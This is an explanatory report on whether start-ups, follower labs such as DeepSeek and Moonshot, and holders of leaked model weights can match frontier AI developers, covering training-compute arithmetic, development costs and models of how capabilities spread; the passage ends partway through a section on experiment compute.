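# Can small actors, or holders of leaked models, match the largest AI developers?

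## What goes into a frontier model, and what it means to match one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and translate contracts, whereas earlier systems did one job each. In 2026 a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and each generation costs them more than the one before. But building a model as good as last year's best gets cheaper every year. People disagree about which of these trends matters more for a start-up, a poor state or a criminal group holding a copied model, partly because they mean different things by "catching up".

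### From text to weights

A frontier model is, at its core, a large language model: a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers used to multiply are the network's parameters, or weights. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful.

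The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Staff first collect and clean the data, which takes a good deal of human labour. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful or worthless text, and balance the sources. Then, in pretraining, a program runs text through the network, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. For frontier models, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and many facts but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

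Post-training makes the base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may approximate human preferences, or it may be an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Automatic checks have driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

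*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, shows how elaborate this has become. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work (multi-step tasks using software tools) and other fields, each with fine-tuning and then RL. It then merged them by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of stronger ones. Its rival Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model in much the same way, with nine specialist teachers, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which the model could try things out, during RL training and evaluation.

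The inputs are chips, electricity, data and skilled people. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development costs of four models from 2020 to 2023. Computing hardware accounted for roughly half or more of the cost, research staff for most of the rest, and energy for only 2–6%. Developers need research staff partly because large training runs go wrong in ways that small ones do not. For instance, DeepSeek's engineers found that a promising way of connecting a network's layers often made training numerically unstable when they stacked many layers, and they had to work out a mathematical constraint to keep it stable.

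### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the amount of calculation it uses, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A rule of thumb gives the figure for pretraining:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many again, so 4 more. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, needs only the first part. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) accordingly counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for generating text. The European Commission (2025) gives the same training rule in its guidelines on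 general-purpose AI, with worked examples: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

Many of the largest models need one correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896. The rest sit idle for that token and do no arithmetic, so $P$ has to be the number of active parameters, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) both recommend. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

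$$C \approx 6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Putting the full 1.6 trillion into the formula would overstate the size of the run by a factor of about 33. This is an easy mistake to make because headlines tend to give the total.

When a developer keeps the token count private, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, planned around roughly 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip delivers about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, somewhat under half its rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, the run comes to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of DeepSeek-V4's. The fraction of peak speed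 is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it.

Neither calculation here includes post-training, which is becoming more important. Each token of an RL attempt takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) finds that RL took about 1.4 million chip-hours in one openly documented development pipeline, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. In small-scale experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for RL rises with scale, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The larger model is about seventy times smaller than the active part of DeepSeek-V4, so these percentages may not apply to frontier models, but the best share probably still rises with scale.

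Developing a model takes more compute than the final training run that produces the released version, because developers also run experiments, generate data and make failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, based on models that are now several generations old. The Commission's guidelines leave much of this out of the official count. A developer need not count exploratory research that only teaches its staff something, or the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. A developer that distils from someone else's model can therefore report a small figure that omits the largest computation its own model depended on.

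### A cheap file that needs expensive hardware

All this work produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters, or weights. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its 1.6 trillion parameters in 4 bits each, or half a byte, so the file takes up somewhat more than 0.8 terabytes. It fits on an ordinary hard drive and costs almost nothing to copy. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, let anyone download the file, and models released this way are called open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no one can recall the weights once they are published. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than with a model they can reach only through its developer's servers.

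Whoever has the file pays for inference but not for training. By the rule of thumb, the computation used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4 would be enough to generate roughly 100 trillion tokens with it. The holder still needs enough memory to load the whole model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model that uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. Mixtral needs only as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model, but all 47 billion parameters have to be loaded because the router may select any expert next. A model with more than a trillion parameters therefore needs data-centre equipment.

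A model's weights are also not enough to make another model. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, its code and some of its training software, but not its training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. People who download K3 can run it and train it further, but they could not rebuild it from what they have, let alone build its successor.

### Four kinds of actor

The largest developers have clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and can afford to use them for many experiments that may fail. New capabilities usually appear in their models first.

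A follower tries to reproduce the largest developers' results with much less compute. It typically has hundreds of employees and thousands of chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best-known followers. The team behind A.X K2, which had 512 chips, is at the lower end of this group. It worked within a Korean government project for "sovereign" AI models.

Small actors are start-ups, university groups, criminal groups and poor states that cannot pay for a large cluster of their own. A follower's success does not prove that a small actor could do the same. A university group with 64 chips, each as productive as those assumed above for A.X K2, would need almost five years to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4, even if nothing went wrong and it already had the data and the recipe.

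Holders of copied weights differ from the others in what they possess, and they can be any size, from a single person with rented servers to a university or an intelligence service. Published weights have so far mostly come from followers, who say their models trail the best closed ones. But a leaked file could be a frontier model itself, which would give its holder the leader's capability at once but no ability to keep up when the leader releases the next model.

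### Three meanings of "match"

In the strictest sense, matching a frontier model means having equal capability at the same time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close enough in July 2026 to start an argument about whether it had done so. Moonshot conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that Moonshot had selected, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). The selection favored K3, since it was dominated by coding, agent and vision tests and included none on biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

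A smaller model released later in the year is similarly uneven. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its open-source model, with 23 billion active parameters, beats one GPT-5.6 variant on a tool-use test and two on a banking test, but is well behind on expert-level science. A claim that somebody has "matched the frontier" is hard to assess without knowing which tasks it refers to.

In a looser sense, a follower matches a frontier model by reaching the same capability later. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a follower's. DeepSeek-V4 is an example. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, it outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September 2025, but DeepSeek judged that the model's reasoning trailed the current frontier by some months. As scaling01 points out, the lag can mean either how long ago the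 leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to get to where the leader is now. The two are equal only if both improve at the same pace, and most published figures give the first because it needs no forecast.

The remaining meaning is that an actor reaches a fixed level of capability that is dangerous regardless of what anyone else has. The EU's AI Act uses both relative and fixed standards. As Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* summarises it, the Act ties "systemic risk" to capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as they improve. It also sets a fixed threshold, presuming such risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Pretraining alone brought DeepSeek-V4 to within about 3% of that threshold, so even light post-training would push the model over it. But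 compute is only a proxy for danger, and a worsening one, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations.

The evidence on actual danger is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This does not show that the models could. But if they could, a model of 2025 quality without safeguards is still dangerous today, no matter how much the leading models have improved since.

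A made-up case shows how much the meanings of "matching" a frontier model can differ. In one competition, according to the same report, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Suppose that this level of skill is enough to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a frontier model first reached it in January. In December, a criminal gang downloads an open-weight model that has just reached the same level. By then the leaders' models find nearly every flaw and need no supervision, so the gang's model is eleven months behind and does not match them. The gang can still shut down the hospital's computers, unless the hospital has used those eleven months, and perhaps the leaders' better models, to repair its software.

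## Three answers: small actors catch up, large developers stay ahead, or everyone arrives later

Whether a gang like that waits eleven months, ten years or forever depends on how AI capabilities spread. Some people expect falling costs and copied model files to put every capability within almost everyone's reach unless governments intervene. Others think only a few companies have enough compute to build a frontier model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the largest developers reach each new capability first, and everyone else gets it later, once the price has fallen.

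### Costs fall and files get copied

People who expect AI to spread often compare it with cryptography, the making and breaking of secret codes. For decades almost all cryptography was done by governments, largely because it was so expensive. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 (about $1 million today) for each Bombe, a machine for breaking German Enigma messages. After the war, researchers needed mainframe computers that cost millions, and the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly did most American work on codes.

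That began to change in the late 1970s, when academic researchers worked out and published public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British intelligence had discovered the same methods a few years earlier but hadn't disclosed them. The published methods included RSA, developed at MIT. For more than a decade they made little difference to ordinary people, because personal computers were too slow to run RSA, and the company selling it nearly went bankrupt. By the early 1990s the computers were fast enough. The internet carried encryption software across borders despite export controls, and by about 2000 the US government had lost control over who could use strong encryption.

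AI resembles cryptography. A model is expensive to design but almost free to copy, and training and running one gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Companies want to sell AI, and some researchers believe on principle that everyone should have it. If the comparison holds, most people are priced out only temporarily. Some proponents expect that by the end of the 2030s, training a model with a human expert's knowledge of every science will cost a few million dollars.

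Falling training costs also make dangerous models easier to steal. A government can help protect them while only a handful of companies have one, but once hundreds of start-ups can train one, a thief can pick the company with the worst security. Proponents who call spread the "default" mean that it will happen if governments do little, and they use the argument to urge governments to act.

They also point out that AI is more worrying than encryption because AI models can help with attack as well as defence. Encryption mostly protects people, so its spread made bank accounts and private messages safer. If home computers had become good at breaking codes instead, the same spread would have exposed every bank and ministry.

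The comparison with encryption is imperfect, though, because extra computing power stops helping much once encryption is strong. A laptop that can run strong encryption protects a message almost as well as the NSA's enormous computers can. AI has not reached such a point so far, and a developer with a thousand times more compute can still build a more capable model. Codebreaking may be a closer parallel, since more computing power keeps helping there. Even encryption took about fifteen years to get from a published method to ordinary users.

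An early version of the argument came from inside Google. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked document claiming that neither company had a "moat", a lasting advantage that competitors cannot copy. Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*, identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer who had posted it for colleagues that April. Sernau thought that independent researchers were making rapid progress with openly available models, and that small models that people could improve quickly would win out over giant ones. These researchers had recently gained access to Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had given it only to approved researchers, but within a week somebody had put the weights online for everyone.

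Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the document, and Sernau was wrong about who would lead. Three years later, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) described the frontier as increasingly a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company publishes the weights of its best models. But Sernau was right that outsiders would have a lot to work with, since anyone can now download models far better than the best of 2023.

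### Compute decides who reaches the frontier

Kan and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres. In the same report, a long piece about Meta dated 9 July 2026, they wrote in passing that Chinese developers are "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", but they didn't argue for this claim. They think a frontier model takes data, talent and compute, and that Meta is the only challenger on track to have enough of all three. Meta was building five data-centre clusters of more than a gigawatt each, and had assigned about 3,000 engineers to making tasks for reinforcement learning.

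A developer with plenty of compute can still fall behind far poorer rivals for a while. Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April, did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Kan and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the short-term disruption of rebuilding Meta's research team from scratch.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues much more fully that compute matters. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To compete at the frontier on a tenth of the compute, a developer has to use it about ten times as efficiently. A better method doesn't narrow the gap if the leaders adopt it too, so followers need gains that the leaders don't share.

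Small actors might catch up by inventing better methods. Having little compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas that save it, while a company planning a very large training run may prefer a method it knows will work. But Epoch AI doubts that this outweighs the leaders' advantages. Most compute at AI companies goes into experiments, so companies with more of it can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute at large scale than at small scale, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. And many of the most important inventions, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

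Followers can also copy leaders' methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy too, and more easily when followers publish their methods. Copying also takes time. A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept improving. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying were a good substitute for doing their own research, they could skip most of those experiments.

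The remaining factor, training on the outputs of the leaders' own models, mostly does favour the followers. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this narrows the gap severalfold, but not tenfold. Overall, it concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but that nobody can rule it out.

The margin is thinner than this conclusion might suggest. If training on other models' outputs were worth a fourfold increase in compute, for example, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to 2.5, and a very good research team might make up much of what remained. The argument is much stronger against a small actor with a thousandth of the leaders' compute.

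Chinese developers may also struggle to buy enough chips to end the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI chips could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Even if Huawei and the Chinese memory makers meet all their targets, Epoch AI doesn't expect them to close the gap this decade. Very large models also run best on systems that link dozens of chips so tightly that they work almost like one, and US export controls keep Chinese buyers from getting the best of these systems.

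### Kimi K3, one week later

On 16 July, seven days after the SemiAnalysis report, Moonshot, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that export controls, the enormous spending on data centres and investors' belief in a "compute moat" all rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She thinks the assumption is wrong because a small laboratory with good research taste can greatly reduce the compute needed to make a frontier model, even if it cannot afford to offer that model to many users.

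Her example was Mooncake, a system Moonshot built because it didn't have enough chips. McNulty (2026) explains how it works in *Scarcity Is a Systems Architect*. Answering a user involves two stages that strain the hardware differently. First the chips process the whole prompt and build a working memory of it, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. Then they generate the answer one token at a time, which mostly involves fetching data from that memory and leaves the arithmetic units with little to do.

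Most operators have traditionally run both stages on the same chips and bought more chips to make up for the waste. Moonshot gave each stage its own machines. It also stores the working memory on ordinary memory chips and disks that would otherwise go unused, so the system doesn't have to process the start of a new prompt again if it matches an earlier one. When too many requests come in, the system rejects those it couldn't answer in time, before using any compute on them.

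This clever engineering saves compute on answering users, while the SemiAnalysis remark was about building models. The two overlap somewhat, because a model in reinforcement learning also has to generate huge numbers of attempts. For training itself, Moonshot says K3's new design and better data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. That is a large gain for one generation, but Moonshot is comparing K3 with its own previous model. OpenAI and Anthropic have been improving their methods too, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the gap to them K3 closed.

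Others went further than Somaia. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* argues that K3 is good because of Moonshot's limitations, since constraints encourage creativity. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and a co-author of the report discussed earlier, partly agreed, writing that a very talented small team with strong research had made up for much of the compute deficit. He also pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. If Moonshot rented many of its chips this way, K3 is better evidence that companies can get around export controls than that compute matters little.

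The original remark still holds if "truly reach the frontier" means matching the best models. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* puts K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six months. But anyone who took the remark to mean that Chinese developers would soon be left far behind was surprised.

McNulty instead concludes from the episode that Moonshot really did reduce the compute needed for training, and that America's remaining advantage is the capacity to serve models to huge numbers of users. Moonshot soon ran short of that capacity, and genaiassembling reports that it had to pause new subscriptions. Such a shortage is a serious problem for a company that wants millions of customers, but it would matter much less to a criminal group that has the weights and needs the model for a single operation.

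The shortage may also encourage companies to release their weights. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that publishing weights lets a company like Moonshot gain influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described open-weight releases as partly an unintended by-product of US export controls, though he put more of the blame on the Chinese government's underestimation of AI risks. Ball is not a neutral observer, since OpenAI competes with Moonshot. If he and Chan are right, the shortage keeps follower companies from taking the lead but also makes their models easier for others to get.

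### Leaders first, everyone else later

Pilz and colleagues start from how a developer turns money into a better model. An investment of $i$ dollars buys a number of operations $b$, and those operations produce a model with performance $p$:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \quad p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

The function $f_h$ depends on how much computation a dollar buys, and $f_a$ on how good the training methods are. Together they make up $f_c$, which Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. By performance they mean something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. Chips and methods both improve over time, so the same investment buys better performance every year:

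$$f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

More efficient training has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. So if a university and OpenAI both have access to an improvement that lets the university train last year's best model, OpenAI can use it to train something better than this year's best.

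Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors with large, medium and small budgets, and a "Capability X" that appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. At the start nobody can afford it. As efficiency improves, the large-budget actor crosses the threshold first, then the medium-budget actor, and eventually the small-budget actor, an individual. By then the large-budget actor has reached much higher performance. Some capabilities appear quite suddenly as performance rises, and the leader may have a temporary monopoly on these.

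Pilz and colleagues expect the same order for dangerous capabilities, with the largest developers first to build models that can automate cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and everyone else gaining the ability later. They conclude that governments should watch the largest developers closely and use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it.

Pilz and colleagues mention two complications. A developer that doesn't test its model thoroughly may release it without noticing the danger, and outsiders could discover it first. Also, some dangerous models may not need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

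Even with general-purpose models, the developers with the most compute don't always arrive first, as Meta's experience with Muse Spark shows. More compute improves a developer's chance of being first, but a badly run project can waste it. Compute still predicts the order of arrival reasonably well for broad groups of actors. For example, a start-up with 64 chips will not be the first to build a general model that can run a cyberattack from start to finish.

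### An example with numbers

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without putting numbers on them, but a simple example shows what the idea implies. Suppose that a leader spends ten times as much as a follower, that both budgets stay fixed, and that the cost of any given capability falls threefold every year. Call the follower's budget 1. The leader's present model costs 10 today, 3.3 in a year and 1.1 in two years, so the follower can afford it slightly after that. In general, if the leader's budget is $R$ times the follower's and costs fall by a factor of $a$ each year, the wait in years is

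$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln a}$$

With $R = 10$ and $a = 3$, this gives 2.1 years. With $R = 100$ it gives 4.2 years, so a gap ten times as large only doubles the wait. Someone with a millionth of the leader's budget would wait about 12.6 years if costs kept falling at the same rate. This is why people who expect AI to spread give little weight to large differences in budget.

Real budgets grow. Pilz and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, and cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023, which comes to nearly a threefold increase per year. If the follower's budget grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it gains from falling prices and from its own growth at once:

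$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (a \times g)}$$

The formula leaves out the leader's growth because the target is the leader's present model. That growth does affect how far ahead the leader is when the follower reaches the target. The table shows some combinations, all assuming that costs fall threefold a year.

| Starting ratio of budgets | Leader's budget each year | Follower's budget each year | Follower reaches the leader's present level after | Ratio of budgets by then |
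|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | fixed | fixed | 2.1 years | 10 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | fixed | fixed | 4.2 years | 100 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | doubles | doubles | 1.3 years | 10 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | doubles | doubles | 2.6 years | 100 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | triples | doubles | 1.3 years | 17 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | triples | fixed | 2.1 years | 100 to 1 |

When both budgets double every year, the wait falls from 2.1 to 1.3 years, but the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute. The wait is shorter because both are advancing faster, so the follower covers the same distance in less time. A short lag can therefore accompany a large gap in capability.

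If the leader's budget triples each year and the follower's doubles, the follower reaches today's frontier in 1.3 years, but its lag grows by almost three months every year. A follower with a fixed budget takes 2.1 years to reach that frontier. By then the leader spends 100 times as much as the follower, which needs another 4.2 years to match the leader's new model. People who say that small actors catch up and people who say that they fall further behind could both be describing this case.

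The example assumes that the follower benefits fully from every improvement. Pilz and colleagues doubt this, because the leading companies have become reluctant to publish their methods. Some also design their own chips, which they probably get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do. If secrecy meant that the follower's costs fell only twofold a year, a follower with a fixed budget would wait 3.3 years instead of 2.1. The example also assumes that everyone has to train their own model, but holders of copied weights don't.

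### When the leader's advantage shrinks

Better performance isn't always useful. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and another tenth of a percent makes little difference. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. A ceiling can be technical, when a model has learned everything it can from its data, or practical, when users no longer notice improvements. In both cases the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else. In the example with fixed budgets of 10 to 1, if the leader had already reached a ceiling, the follower would catch up in 2.1 years and stay level. Quickly diminishing returns have a similar effect even without a strict ceiling.

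In a winner-takes-all market, the company that was first can stay dominant even after others have built equally good models. It may have built its model into products that people already use, or have lower costs because it is bigger. A small advantage can also be worth a lot when people use models to compete against each other. In financial trading, for example, a firm that is slightly faster than its competitors can take most of the profit. In such competition, a follower's model may be nearly as good as the leader's and still earn very little.

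Ceilings matter most when assessing danger. For the gang attacking the hospital, the skill needed for the attack is a practical ceiling, and a model better than that adds little. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could defend against attackers with weaker models by using their stronger models to find software flaws first, or by running far more copies to make up for a small difference in quality. They are less hopeful about biology, since even an excellent model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one.

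People who think AI capabilities spread by default can accept nearly all of this. They usually agree that the largest developers will discover dangerous capabilities first, giving governments time to act. But they expect everyone to have those capabilities eventually, and they doubt that secrecy or export controls can do more than delay this.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into such a calculation. The budget ratio should include all development spending, so a small actor may be much further behind than the price of a final training run suggests. How fast costs fall matters just as much, and so does whether they fall as fast for outsiders as for the companies that make the improvements.

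It is also unclear how much followers depend on the leaders' models. If K3's results owe a lot to the outputs of American models, the leaders could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their best models. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, posted that those outputs alone seem unable to explain K3's results. If he is right, restricting access would lengthen the lag by less.

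Epoch AI points out that the leading developers can use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. In April 2026, it thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected this to change within a few years.

Using a copied model depends on whether frontier developers can keep their weights secret, and on how much hardware and skill it takes to run and adapt them. K3 is already too large for one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, according to The Decoder.

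People who agree on when a capability will spread could still disagree about how much the delay helps, which depends on how quickly defenders can use the extra time. A software company can send out a fix within days, but a hospital may take months to install it, and developing a vaccine can take years.

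## What it costs to develop a frontier model

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development that year. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run of one model, so it isn't comparable with the $5 billion, which is about 900 times as large. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent only about $500 million on final training runs, and that amount covered several models.

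Published figures for "the cost of a model" often differ a hundredfold because they cover different expenses. The smallest usually covers only the final training run, priced as if the developer had rented the chips for just those weeks. A larger one covers all the compute used in development. Others give the price of buying the whole cluster, which the developer can reuse for later models. Only some figures include researchers' pay.

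### Renting, owning and buying

Cottier and colleagues, whose breakdown of development costs came up earlier, also priced the final training runs of 41 models released between 2015 and 2023. Each was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Their preferred method charges a run for the value that its chips lose while they are working on it, plus electricity. Chips lose value because newer ones do more computation for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, which leads to this formula for the hardware:

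$$\text{cost} \approx V \times \frac{H}{8760} \times 0.32$$

Here $V$ is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the server and the network, $H$ is the number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which $V$ falls at the start. The loss over a full year is only 28% because the rate applies to a shrinking value. If $V$ is $40,000, for example, each chip-hour costs about $1.47 before electricity.

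The simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price, which gives estimates about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think this overstates what the largest developers pay, because those developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. It may be more accurate for a follower that rents its chips.

Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million by the preferred method, while buying the hardware OpenAI used would have cost $800 million. The first figure is much lower because the chips were used for GPT-4 for only a few months and were still useful afterwards. It is the relevant figure for a company that already owns a cluster and is deciding whether to train another model. A newcomer that cannot rent hardware would need the full $800 million before it could start training.

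Chips made up only about half the cost of a cluster's hardware, so an estimate based on chips alone would be too low. On average, chips accounted for 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the servers for 29%, and the network linking the servers for 17%.

The cost of a frontier model's final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate based on rental prices was almost the same, at 2.5. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

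Electricity was a small part of the cost, but getting enough of it in one place was already becoming difficult. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra had needed 35 megawatts, and that, by a naive extrapolation, power demand would reach gigawatts by 2029. Meta's planned clusters of more than a gigawatt each suggest that this may happen sooner.

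### Budgets have grown faster than training runs

The data in that study end in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database of models up to July 2026, again counting hardware wear and energy. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about a doubling every year, which would put it at around $400 million. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought it to more than $700 million by then.

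The real record may be higher, because the leading developers disclose little about individual runs. Still, some forecasts now look too high. Cottier and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year and might spend ten billion within two more years. The public estimates include no run of that size.

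Company budgets have grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's comparison of the biggest users of AI chips.

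Some of this money pays for inference, which means answering customers' questions, rather than for developing models. Anthropic's projected 2025 expenses totaled $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, according to a breakdown by Epoch AI that relies on reporting by The Information. In a single quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about as much on compute as it had expected to spend on everything in 2025.

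Spending figures for the whole industry are larger still, and even less useful for estimating what a model costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in AI in 2026, and Epoch AI describes the industry's capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. These sums pay for buildings, power contracts and chips that will serve many purposes for years. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

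Owning equipment like a leading developer's would take tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Even Anthropic can't pay for such construction out of its profits. It announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Lenders will finance a company whose revenue is growing fast, but a university or a start-up with no customers could not borrow on that scale.

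### Most development compute goes into experiments

If the most expensive known run costs a few hundred million dollars and the leaders spend tens of billions a year, most of their money must go elsewhere. Inference accounts for part of the difference, and Denain and Wu examined the rest.

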